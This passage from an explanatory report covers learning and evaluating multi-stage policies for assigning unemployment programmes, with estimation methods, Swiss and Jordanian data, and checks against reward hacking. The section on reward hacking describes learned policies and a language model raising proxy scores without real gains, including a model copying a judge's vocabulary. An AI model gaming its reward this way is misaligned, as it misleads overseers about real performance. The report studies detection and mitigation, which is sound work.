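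When there are two stages, the computer starts with the second. It uses the records to estimate the result each programme would produce for each possible history, and the probability that caseworkers would choose that programme. It combines these estimates into a doubly robust score for every client and programme, and picks the rule in the agency's policy class with the highest average score.

For clients who finished a course without finding work, the prediction might be 9 months of work after a wage subsidy and 7 after a job club. If caseworkers gave the subsidy to a quarter of these clients, and one recipient then worked 10 months, that client's subsidy score is 9 + (10 − 9)/0.25 = 13. The client's job-club score stays at 7 because there is no job-club result to correct it with.

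When the computer moves back to the first stage, it estimates how well each programme would work if the new second-stage rule chose what came next. If it relied on what caseworkers actually chose next, a good first programme could look poor because caseworkers tended to follow it with the wrong one.

Two simpler methods are Q-learning, which is common in reinforcement learning, and pure weighting. Q-learning relies only on the predicted results, and if those are wrong, its policy can be far from the best. Pure weighting relies only on the probabilities of caseworkers' choices, and its estimates can vary so much that it picks a poor policy by chance. Using both the predictions and the probabilities protects against errors in either, but not if both are badly wrong.

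Sakaguchi also makes the predictions for each person with models trained on other people. This technique, called cross-fitting, prevents a flexible model from memorising a person's result and then appearing to predict it. Choosing rules one stage at a time is also much easier than searching every combination of first-stage and second-stage rules.

Sakaguchi's real data come from Project STAR, an American experiment with class sizes in schools. The method learned whether to place each child in a small class or in a regular class with a teaching assistant, first for kindergarten and again for first grade, when it could use the child's progress so far. The estimated results were better than those of giving every child the same type of class. This is encouraging for short sequences of decisions, but a job centre has more options, and its staff don't assign clients at random.

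### Two periods of help in Switzerland

*Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* uses the same kind of doubly robust estimate on Swiss employment records. It compares 20 policies fixed in advance instead of searching for the best one. Each policy assigns a programme for the first three months, then another programme or none for people who stay unemployed throughout.

The data cover four kinds of programme:

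- Job-search assistance teaches people how to find and apply for work.
- Training courses cover languages, computing and vocational skills.
- Employment programmes provide unpaid work outside the regular labour market.
- A temporary wage subsidy tops up the income of people who accept a temporary job that pays less than their unemployment benefit.

The wage subsidy did best on average. The table shows how many more months people worked in a 30-month period if they started with the subsidy instead of another programme.

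| Subsidy compared with | Second period left as it was | No programme in the second period | Same programme again if still unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search assistance | 2.65 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Training course | 1.94 | 2.75 | 2.27 |
| Employment programme | 2.53 | 2.72 | 2.90 |

The subsidy's length doesn't seem to explain its advantage. The median subsidy lasted 65 working days, compared with 23 for job-search assistance and 80 for employment programmes. The subsidy still did better whether every programme was given one period or up to two.

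People who spoke little of the local language gained more than average from receiving the subsidy instead of a long training course. This is surprising, since the training courses include language classes. People who had already received a subsidy in an earlier spell of unemployment gained more than average from the other programmes, so repeating the subsidy may make it less useful. A learned policy could take both differences into account, unlike a rule that gave everyone the subsidy.

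The results also depended on how the analysis handled time. When it adjusted only for what the agency knew at the start, a period in an employment programme appeared to add 2.74 months of work compared with job-search assistance. When it also adjusted for what happened between the two periods, the advantage fell to 1.47 months. A policy trained on the first estimate would send too many people to employment programmes.

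The order of programmes is another example. If everyone had to complete both programmes, a training course followed by a subsidy led to 1.65 more months of work than the reverse order. But when people who found work in the first period could skip the second programme, the difference was only 0.19 months, which could easily be due to chance.

These findings don't show that a subsidy is better than no help, because everyone in the sample entered some programme. They may also be biased in the subsidy's favour, because a client can use it only with a temporary job, and someone who can get such a job may be easier to employ in ways the records don't show.

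### No unrecorded reasons

To learn from records, an agency has to assume that it knows everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the client's later result. This must hold at every stage. In symbols, if $H_t$ is the client's recorded history at stage $t$, $A_t$ is the programme the caseworker chose and $Y(a)$ is the result that programme $a$ would produce, then

$$Y(a) \perp A_t \mid H_t$$

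The symbol $\perp$ means the two are unrelated. Among clients with the same recorded history, those who got a programme must have the same prospects, on average, as those who didn't.

One unrecorded fact can make this false. Suppose half of a centre's clients have a private job lead and will work 12 months whether or not they take a course. The other half will work 6 months either way, so the course has no effect on anyone. Caseworkers know who has a lead, and they send 20% of the clients with a lead and 80% of the others on the course. Clients who took the course then work an average of 7.2 months, and those who didn't work 10.8. If the records don't include job leads, the course appears to reduce time in work by 3.6 months. Adding more records of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around this estimate but wouldn't correct it.

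Hu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they learn thresholds for busy systems. They consider it reasonable because staff usually base their decisions on facts available to the system when a person arrives. This may be true of an online support desk, but a counsellor who has talked with Maria for half an hour knows things that nobody recorded.

Switzerland offers better conditions for this analysis than most places because clients there get a caseworker at random, so the main problem is to record what caseworkers take into account. The analysis uses seven years of employment and earnings history, local job-market conditions, and caseworkers' ratings of how hard people were looking for work. For the second decision, it adds later events and new ratings of people's employability and need for qualifications. Even so, no test on the same records could prove that nothing important is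 missing.

A lottery prevents selection bias in the decision it controls. In the JTPA trial, a lottery decided who could enter the programme, but not what a centre later offered each trainee. To study a sequence of interventions, researchers can hold a new lottery at each stage, in a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial. Sakaguchi points out that these trials can still have problems if people refuse their assigned programme or drop out between stages.

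### Some chance of every action

For each kind of person, the records must also include some who got the programme that the policy would choose, a requirement known as **overlap**. If caseworkers never give a subsidy to people under 25, the records can't show what a subsidy would do for them. A model will still produce a prediction, but only by assuming that young people respond like older ones.

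Overlap can fail because of a law, an entry requirement or a course that is always full, or because a client's situation changes. In the Swiss data, someone who found work in the first period could enter a second programme only after losing that job within the next three months, and hardly anyone did. Estimates for a policy that puts everyone through two programmes therefore depend on a few unusual people.

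Sakaguchi's version of the condition applies only to actions that the policy class allows, so it is easier to meet than it sounds. An agency that forbids subsidies for clients under 25 needs no records of such subsidies. It still needs records of every combination that the computer may choose, so each added option makes the condition stricter.

The Swiss analysis dropped about 7% of people because their estimated chance of getting one of the programmes was too extreme for a fair comparison. They were more likely to live in German-speaking areas, and had longer spells of past unemployment and more government support. The results are therefore less informative about some of the people who may need the most help. An agency that learned a policy this way would need a separate rule for the people dropped, or have to leave those decisions to caseworkers.

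The two requirements can conflict. Recording more facts makes it less likely that an important reason for the caseworker's choice is missing, but those facts may then predict the choice almost perfectly. If every client with a given history gets the same course, there are no similar clients who got different help to compare them with. Learning works best when similar clients get different help for reasons unrelated to how they would fare, such as which caseworker was free that day.

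The problem can get worse once an agency adopts a learned policy. If the policy always assigns the same intervention to clients with the same history, the new records will contain no alternatives to compare. Where two options look about equally good, the agency could choose between them by lottery for a small share of clients and record the probability of each option being chosen.

### Evaluating a new policy with old decisions

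**Off-policy evaluation** uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) gives a medical example, a policy for treating intensive-care patients with sepsis, which is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained it on one set of hospital records and tested it on another, but both sets showed only the treatments doctors had chosen.

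The most direct method is to find past cases in which staff happened to do what the new policy would have done. Those cases are not typical, because staff take some actions more often than others. Each matching case therefore gets a weight equal to one divided by the probability of its recorded actions:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,Y_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_{it}=\pi_t(H_{it})\}}{e_t(H_{it},A_{it})}$$

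Here $e_t$ is the probability that a caseworker would choose the recorded action for someone with that history. $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the policy would have chosen the same action and 0 if not, so one mismatch removes the whole case.

If caseworkers chose the policy's action with probability 0.2 at each of two stages, 1 case in 25 matches the policy at both stages, and each matching case is weighted by 25. With four stages, 1 case in 625 matches, and the weight is 625. The next table applies this to 10,000 clients whose months of work have a standard deviation of 10. The last column gives the standard error of the average months of work among the expected number of matching cases.

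| Stages | Weight of a matching case | Expected matching cases | Standard error, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 625 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 15,625 | Fewer than 1 | No usable estimate |

An agency could tell apart two-stage policies that differ by a couple of months of work. With four stages, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and one client who did unusually well could make a bad policy look excellent. The agency would need 250,000 clients to compare four-stage policies as precisely as two-stage ones.

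Real weights are also uneven. If caseworkers chose the policy's action for a particular client with probability 0.02 at both stages, that client would count 2,500 times. Three days of intensive care involve 18 decisions, so even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time, a patient whose treatment matched it at every decision would count 262,144 times.

### Making long sequences manageable

The simplest remedy is to study fewer decisions. The Swiss analysis groups events into two three-month periods because the median time between programme starts was three months. Clients met their caseworker about twice in the first period, and the analysis assumes that the choice of programme didn't change at every meeting. Longer periods give more matching cases but hide changes within each period.

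An agency can also evaluate policies that stay close to current practice. Suppose caseworkers' decisions match a new policy 80% of the time at three stages and 20% at the fourth. A case that matches at all four stages then counts about 10 times instead of 625. Changing one decision at a time is slower than replacing the whole process, but the agency can learn from its records whether each change is likely to help.

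Doubly robust estimates reduce the damage that large weights do. The Swiss analysis uses this form for two stages:

$$\hat V_i=\nu+\frac{m_1}{e_1}\,(\mu-\nu)+\frac{m_1m_2}{e_1e_2}\,(Y-\mu)$$

Here $\nu$ is the result predicted for the client at the start and $\mu$ is the updated prediction before the second stage, both assuming that the client follows the policy. $m_1$ and $m_2$ are 1 if the recorded action at that stage matches the policy and 0 if not. Suppose both probabilities are 0.2 and a client is predicted to work 12 months, then 13, and actually works 15. If the recorded actions match the policy at both stages, the client contributes 12 + 5 + 50 = 67, whereas plain weighting would give 25 × 15 = 375. If the first action doesn't match, the client contributes 12 instead of 0. One person's result therefore has less influence on the average than under plain weighting.

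This works because the large weights multiply only the prediction errors, which are usually smaller than the results themselves. The estimate is right on average if, for each period, either the predictions or the probabilities are right. But if nobody in the records followed the policy to the end, the last correction is always zero and the estimate depends entirely on the predictions.

Dropping people with extreme weights, or capping those weights, also makes estimates steadier. Dropping people changes whom the result describes, as in the Swiss data, and capping introduces some bias. An agency should report how many people it dropped and how much the estimate changes with a different cutoff.

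With more stages, researchers usually need stronger assumptions. For example, they might fit a marginal structural model in which each extra month in a programme has the same effect. They can then use data on shorter and longer sequences to estimate the result of one that few people followed. This takes far less data, but the estimate will be wrong if the third month is much more useful than the first.

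Another approach is to model what happens to the client separately from what happens to the agency. The JTPA planner makes thousands of decisions a year, but the largest weight in its estimates is 3 because it uses the trial only to estimate the effect of one decision on one person. Simple arithmetic then links the decisions through the budget. If each person went through several stages of help, the weights would multiply.

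Hu and colleagues use the same separation when they have to learn the system's behaviour from records. They estimate each person's gain from treatment with standard methods. Then they count how often the queue moved from each length to each other length, with and without a new treatment, and calculate how selective to be at each queue length.

For a centre with 1,000 types of client and 20 possible queue lengths, a general-purpose program would treat each combination as a separate state and try to learn how each of the 20,000 states leads to the others. Hu and colleagues' method has to learn only how the 20 queue lengths change. Its guaranteed limit on the loss from using an estimated policy is at least 140 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. The actual improvement may be less, because that figure compares two worst-case limits.

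The method still needs good records of the queue. Errors in predicting how the queue moves can do more harm than errors in estimating people's gains, especially if congestion takes a long time to clear. Like other arrival models, the method also doesn't suit Maria's second meeting, when her earlier course is part of her history.

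## Checking whether a policy exploits its reward

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would score on the reward the agency has chosen. If that reward is a proxy, the agency needs other evidence to tell whether a high score means that clients are better off or only that the policy exploits a weakness in the measure.

**Reward hacking** means raising the proxy reward while the intended result stagnates or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," but some measures remain useful as targets, and researchers have tried to work out when.

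### When the proxy can rise while the true result falls

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value according to the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

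An agency that switched from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would see its score improve while its results got worse.

Suppose a job centre can run any combination of three equally useful weekly workshops, on CVs, interviews and computing. If the proxy counts only the CV and interview workshops, a timetable with a higher score is never less useful than one with a lower score. If it counts only the CV workshop, the proxy is hackable, because running that workshop alone scores higher than running the other two together, which would be more useful.

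Even the proxy that counts two workshops fails if the centre can vary its timetable from week to week. Running the computing workshop every week and the CV workshop every other week gives an average of 1.5 workshops a week but a score of only 0.5. Running the CV workshop alone gives one workshop a week and a score of 1, so the timetable with fewer workshops scores higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if a policy may use any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Some imperfect proxies are safe when the agency chooses from a finite list of policies.

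Almost any proxy an agency could use is therefore hackable, but a policy won't necessarily hack it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability alone doesn't show whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

A more practical definition compares the policy with what the agency already does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require a proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward under current practice. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy achieves a lower true reward than current practice. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars had to keep traffic moving, with average speed as the proxy. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic go faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

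By this definition, the wage at exit may not have been a proxy for women's gains under JTPA, since groups of women with higher wages tended to gain less. The definition is also too narrow to cover a policy that doubled reported successes but left clients as well off as before.

More recent theory asks what happens as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the true result plus an error. They distinguish three outcomes:

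- In the benign case, the true result keeps improving, although the proxy becomes almost useless for ranking the options with the highest scores.
- In the weak case, the true result stays below its maximum however high the proxy goes.
- In the strong case, the true result falls towards its minimum.

The benign case arises when the true results and the errors both follow a bell curve and the errors are not too large. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, the errors are occasionally enormous and tend to be largest where the true result is poor. Something similar could happen if training contractors reported their own placements. A contractor that helped nobody would have the most reason to invent placements, so a policy that favoured the highest reported totals could send clients to the worst contractor.

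An agency rarely knows in advance which case it faces. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that optimisation needs a limit because nobody can tell beforehand where a proxy will break down. The paper is about people losing control of general-purpose AI, where the stakes are far higher than in a job centre, but an agency can't tell beforehand either.

### Four ways to raise the score without helping more

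An **adaptive** system, which changes its policy in response to results, can exploit a measure, and so can an ordinary ranked list.

| How the score rises | Example | Does it need an adaptive system? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting people who would have succeeded anyway | Course places go to clients with recent work experience | No, any ranking by expected outcome level does this |
| Selecting on estimation error | The agency expands the programme with the highest of 100 uncertain estimates | No, any ranking of uncertain estimates does this |
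| Changing what is recorded | A case closes on the first day of a short job | A fixed ranking can't do it, but staff with a target can, and so can a policy that learns when to close cases |
| Changing who stays in the data | Extra appointments lead jobless clients to give up their claims | A fixed rule can cause it by accident, while an adaptive system can learn to rely on it |

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about language models. Generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one can exploit a scorer's mistakes even if the model learns nothing. A larger pool of answers is more likely to contain one that the scorer overrates.

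Learning matters more when the policy's actions affect the records, for example if it chooses when a case closes. JTPA managers timed exits because they understood the target, but a policy could learn to do the same from past scores alone.

People outside the system may also adapt. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news recommender that maximises clicks and may lead editors to write more sensational headlines. Training providers could prepare clients for whatever test the agency counts, even if the agency never updates its policy.

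The effect of people leaving the data is easy to miss. Suppose 100 people claim unemployment benefit and the agency considers requiring more appointments:

| After six months | Usual appointments | More appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Found work | 40 | 36 |
| Gave up the claim without a job | 10 | 30 |
| Still claiming | 50 | 34 |
| Share off the register | 50% | 66% |
| Share in work, leaving out those who gave up | 44% | 51% |
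| Share in work, counting everyone | 40% | 36% |

Two of the three success rates rise even though fewer people find work. Only the rate that counts everyone who registered falls. The figures are invented, but the agency could face this problem whenever it stops tracking people who leave. The people who gave up may also turn to another welfare service, whose costs don't appear in the job centre's reward.

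### A risk tool that measured parents' cooperation

A record can also measure the wrong thing from the start. The Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM) is a form that child-welfare caseworkers use to rate the risks in a family. More than 30 US states have adopted it, and agencies have used its data to build newer algorithms.

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* re-examined data on 2,000 cases from Washington State, using the items on the form to predict the overall risk rating. One of the strongest predictors was the parents' "cooperation with agency". Each step towards higher risk on that item was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a higher overall rating.

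This item measures how parents responded to the caseworker, not whether the help made the child safer. A parent who refuses an unsuitable parenting class may look riskier than one who attends it and learns nothing. Cooperation is still relevant, since earlier research links families' engagement to whether abuse recurs. But engagement also depends on the skill of the caseworker, who gives the rating without input from the parents.

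The study is early and didn't train a policy, but it suggests that a policy rewarded for lowering the risk score could choose whatever help parents accept most readily, even if that help did nothing for the child. A job centre would run a similar risk if it rewarded a policy for attendance at meetings or completed action plans.

### What to expect from an apparent gain of 12 points

Estimation error is a problem even when the agency has chosen the right reward. Suppose an agency has estimated the impact of many programmes on employment. The true impacts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each estimate contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. One programme appears to raise employment by 12 points.

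The variance of the true impacts is $2^2 = 4$, and the variance of the noise is $5^2 = 25$. If both follow a bell curve, the expected true impact is

$$12 \times \frac{4}{4+25} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

A true impact of 12 points would be six standard deviations above average, which almost never happens. It is much more likely that the impact is small and was overestimated by chance. The programme also has about a one in five chance of reducing employment.

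The gap between the estimate and the truth widens as the agency searches through more options. The next table uses the same assumptions and shows what to expect from the option with the highest estimate:

| Options compared | Highest estimate, points | Its expected true impact, points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 | 2.4 |

Comparing 1,000 options instead of 10 finds a better programme, but the real improvement is only 1.3 points, while the apparent improvement is 9.2.

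Statisticians call this the **winner's curse**. *Valuing Winners* (2026) presents three definitions of its size. An agency that wants to know what its chosen programme will achieve should use the definition that compares the estimate with that programme's true result. Of the other two, one compares the estimate with the best result any programme could have achieved, and the other focuses on the comparison with a control, such as current practice. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), the bias grows with the noise and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. It is therefore worst when improvements are small and data is limited, as is often the case in employment services.

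*Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) compared ways of deciding how much to ask each donor for in fundraising. Asking for 25% more than the donor's largest previous gift appeared to be the second-best policy, but correcting for the winner's curse left too little evidence that it worked.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that a search for the best policy can exploit the errors of even a very accurate prediction model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that if an agency uses the same data to choose a policy and to evaluate it, its estimate of the policy's value will be too high, even if the prediction errors average out to zero.

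The standard remedy is to choose the policy using some people's records and evaluate it on other people's. Cross-fitting the predictions, as Sakaguchi does, isn't enough if the final policy was fitted to everyone's results. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that cross-fitting in that situation could make the estimate even more optimistic. The policy has selected people who happened to do well, and the doubly robust correction adds their good luck back into the estimate.

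A sound alternative is to split the people in the data into groups and evaluate on each group a policy learned from the others. The result describes how well the learning procedure works on average, which may differ slightly from the value of the policy the agency adopts. This deals with estimation error, but the held-out records may still contain a bad proxy or false entries.

### Outcomes outside the reward and a random comparison group

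The easiest check is to measure outcomes that the reward leaves out. If a policy maximises employment after 90 days, the agency could also track earnings after a year, returns to the register and claims that people abandon. Wahi describes a change to a language model's instructions that raised one pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its task.

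These outcomes must stay out of the reward, because a policy trained on them could exploit them too. They don't need to be perfect; Wahi recommends stating what an independent measure covers instead of treating it as the truth. The main weakness of these outcomes is that they can't be used to identify people who would have succeeded anyway, since those people usually have good earnings and stable jobs too.

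Checking whether a policy exploits its reward requires a comparison group. The agency can assign clients by lottery to either the new policy or current practice, then compare outcomes for everyone in the two groups, including people who leave the register. This gives an estimate of the policy's impact that was not used to choose the policy.

The comparison needs to be large enough to detect the likely gain, which may be much smaller than the gain estimated from the records. If about half of clients normally find work, the agency needs around 270 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point improvement with the same probability takes around 9,800 in each group. With only 270 in each group, the agency would probably miss a real gain of 1.7 points.

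A lottery also means that some clients don't get what the agency believes is the better option. This is easier to justify when there aren't enough places for everyone or when the evidence is weak. If the new policy is clearly harmful, the agency should stop the trial before reaching the planned number of clients.

### Auditing successes and increasing the policy's influence in steps

A randomised comparison can still mislead if staff or the policy record results differently in the two groups. To detect this, auditors check a random sample of recorded successes against payroll data or by phoning the clients. If they check 200 job placements and can't confirm 30, the estimated rate of false successes is 15%, give or take about 5 percentage points. The agency should audit both groups, because a 15% rate in each would inflate the totals without necessarily favouring the new policy.

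Audits can also compare structured ratings with the notes caseworkers write. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* did this for WARM. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form had a "no risk" rating for that problem in 31.5% of cases. For financial hardship, the share was 27.2%. The form also listed children as unable to protect themselves in 45.4% of cases where the notes indicated no such risk.

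These disagreements can have causes other than error. For example, the form might record past abuse while the notes indicate no continuing risk because a parent had acted to protect the child. An auditor would need to look at individual cases before deciding which record was right. This is slow, but it can uncover problems that the totals don't show.

The last check is to increase the policy's influence gradually and compare the proxy with later results. Wahi's warning sign is that the proxy rises from one step to the next while an independent measure of the intended result falls. Suppose a job centre randomly assigns clients to groups in which the policy may change different shares of caseworkers' decisions:

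| Decisions the policy may change | In work after 90 days | Extra months of work over two years, compared with current practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 46% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.1 |

At 50%, the 90-day result is the best of the three, but most of the long-term gain is gone. The policy is still slightly better than current practice, so it wouldn't count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But the agency should still return to 25%, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance.

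Running the groups at the same time avoids waiting two years between steps. A surrogate index could give an earlier warning, although surrogacy may fail at the step where the policy starts exploiting the early results. The steps should also be small, because the true reward can rise with the proxy and then suddenly collapse, as it did in earlier experiments described by Skalse and colleagues. Other patterns are possible, including a decline followed by an improvement, so results from two steps are not enough to predict the result of a third.

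If the agency fixes a weakness in its measure, it has to repeat the checks, because a policy trained on the new measure may exploit a different weakness. Some JTPA centres seem to have exploited a new weakness after the switch to the 13-week measure.

### Staying close to current practice

Checks find a problem after it has begun, so an agency can also limit how far the policy departs from what caseworkers already do. The link between the proxy reward and the true result is better known for those practices.

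Laidlaw and colleagues work out how much protection this gives. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under current practice. Let $\chi^2$ measure how much the new policy changes the mix of situations and actions, with 0 meaning no change. The true reward is certain to improve if

$$\text{proxy gain} > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

where the proxy gain is in standard deviations under current practice. The result applies only if the policy avoids situations and actions that never occur at present.

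Suppose all clients are alike, caseworkers give 20% of them a wage subsidy, and $r$ is 0.6. If the policy raises the share to 30%, then $\chi^2 = 0.3^2/0.2 + 0.7^2/0.8 - 1 = 0.0625$, and the proxy has to rise by more than 0.2 standard deviations to justify the change. If the policy raises the share to 60%, then $\chi^2$ is 1 and the proxy has to rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this kind of limit in several simulators. The table shows the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

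| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proxy got wrong | Counted speed instead of travel time | Ignored the political cost of restrictions | Favoured cheap treatment over health |
| Existing policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

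Without a limit on how far it could depart from the existing policy, every policy did far worse than the existing one. Policies kept close to the existing one avoided this and achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. The limit can therefore rule out most of the possible improvement. This loss may be especially large where current practice is poor, as in the German study in which caseworkers' assignments did no better than random ones.

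Limiting how far each decision could depart from the existing policy failed to improve on that policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators. Giving a patient slightly less insulin each time can eventually lead to dangerous glucose levels. Similarly, a job centre that slightly lengthened every gap between meetings could lose touch with clients. The agency should compare the situations clients end up in under the new and existing policies, such as months without contact, as well as individual decisions.

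These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the limit. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that nobody could do this in practice.

### Cautious estimates and simple rules

The agency can also reduce each estimate according to its uncertainty, which statisticians call **shrinkage**. In the earlier example, shrinkage reduces the estimate from 12 points to 1.7. If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage gives the agency a realistic forecast but doesn't change which programme ranks first.

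The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose a second programme has an estimated impact of 5 points with a noise standard deviation of 1. Its expected true impact is $5 \times 4/(4+1) = 4$ points, so it is a better choice than the programme with the estimate of 12. However, new programmes and those for small groups have noisy estimates, so a cautious agency may never try them often enough to find out whether they work. Reserving a few places for experiments would help.

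Liu and colleagues assume a given correlation between the proxy and the true reward, then train a policy to do well under the worst true reward consistent with it. In five simulated settings, their policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and were competitive on the true reward. One version of their method shows which parts of the reward the policy is most vulnerable to, which could help an agency decide what to audit.

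However, a policy designed to handle unlikely rewards may give up real benefits. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this danger and found no principled way to choose the correlation. They selected values from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the simulator, so an agency would need to report how much its policy changes with the assumed correlation.

Using a short list of simple rules limits the search. An agency that compares 10 published rules has fewer chances to pick one whose estimate is high by luck than an agency that compares 1,000, and staff can see what each rule does. Skalse and colleagues' result for finite lists also means that some imperfect proxies are safe for a short list of rules, but the agency's own proxy may not be one of them.

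A simple rule matches people to programmes less precisely. In the German records, one such rule achieved less than half the estimated improvement of assignment by individual impact. This loss may be acceptable if the more complicated policy's advantage is largely estimation error, which a random comparison can show.

A simple rule can still be harmful. The rule "close the case of anyone who misses a meeting" would quickly reduce the number of people on the register. Wahi makes a similar point about language models, where a small change can be enough to exploit an existing weakness. The agency should therefore apply the same checks to a one-line rule as to a neural network.

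## What field trials have found

Researchers have run trials of four systems that choose help for real people. Two served jobseekers, one placed refugees in Swiss regions, and one picked which mothers an Indian health programme should phone. Each contained some parts of a reinforcement-learning policy for a job centre, but none was a complete one.

| Trial | Method | Measure the system tried to raise | How close to reinforcement learning |
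|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search help in Jordan, 2019 | Contextual bandit | Employment soon after the help | Learns as results arrive, but makes one choice per person |
| Emails to jobseekers in France, 2023 | Contextual bandit | Visits to a web page within a week | Learns as results arrive, but makes one choice per person |
| Calls to mothers in India, 2020–2025 | Restless bandit | Weeks in which a mother listens to a message | Plans over many weeks, using a model learned from past records |
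| Refugee placement in Switzerland, 2020–2023 | Prediction with constrained optimisation | Share of months in work over three years | Not reinforcement learning, since it makes one placement per case and doesn't experiment |

### Job-search help in Jordan

In 2019, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran a trial of job-search help with 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians. The options were a small cash grant, information, psychological support and no help. Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, used an algorithm to assign more people to the options that seemed to work best for people like them. They wanted to estimate each option's effect precisely while also benefiting participants during the trial.

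Their algorithm builds on **Thompson sampling**, a method from 1933. For each option, it keeps a range of plausible success rates. When a new person arrives, it draws one rate at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. Its chance of picking an option is therefore about equal to the probability, given the evidence so far, that the option is best.

Take a simpler case with two options and no prior knowledge. Of the first 20 people who get cash, 3 find work, and of the first 20 who get information, 1 does. If all success rates were equally plausible at the start, the plausible rates for cash now follow a Beta(4, 18) distribution, where the first number is the successes plus one and the second is the failures plus one. For information, the distribution is Beta(2, 20). A random draw for cash beats a random draw for information 83% of the time, so about 8 of the next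 10 people get cash. Suppose none of those 8 finds work, but one of the 2 who get information does:

| | Cash | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Found work, first 40 people | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Chance of getting this option next | 83% | 17% |
| Found work, first 50 people | 3 of 28 | 2 of 22 |
| Chance of getting this option next | 55% | 45% |

Ten results were enough to turn a strong preference into a weak one. With more results, the ranges narrow and the program settles on one option.

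In Jordan, the researchers "tempered" this process so that every option always had at least a 5% chance. With four options, a program can achieve this by following Thompson sampling 80% of the time and choosing purely at random otherwise:

$$p(a) = 0.8 \times p_{\text{Thompson}}(a) + 0.05$$

With the 5% floor, an option that Thompson sampling would pick 83% of the time has a 71% chance of being picked, and one that it would almost never pick still has a 5% chance. The floor keeps an option in the trial even if its early results are unlucky. It also helps with later off-policy evaluation by capping the weight of any matching case at 20.

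The program used a hierarchical model to target the help. This kind of model estimates effects separately for different groups of people, but moves a small group's estimate closer to those of the other groups.

According to the 2020 version of *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, cash, information and psychological support all had close to zero immediate effect on employment, but targeting them raised employment by 1 percentage point, or 20%. This implies that only about 5% of people would have been in work without targeting. Such a small gain is hard to detect, since the standard error would have been about 0.7 points even if the researchers had split all 3,770 participants evenly between targeted and random help.

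After four months, cash had a sizable effect on Syrians' employment and earnings. The algorithm could not use this result because it learned from employment measured earlier, when cash seemed to have very little effect. Waiting longer to measure employment would have given the algorithm a better reward but far fewer chances to adapt during the trial.

### The 2026 re-analysis of the Jordan trial

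If an option makes no difference to many people, several targeting rules may be equally good. The original analysis assumed a single best rule. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, from October 2026, drops that assumption. It estimates the gap between the best rule in a chosen class and a baseline, such as giving help at random:

$$\theta^* = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) - V(q)$$

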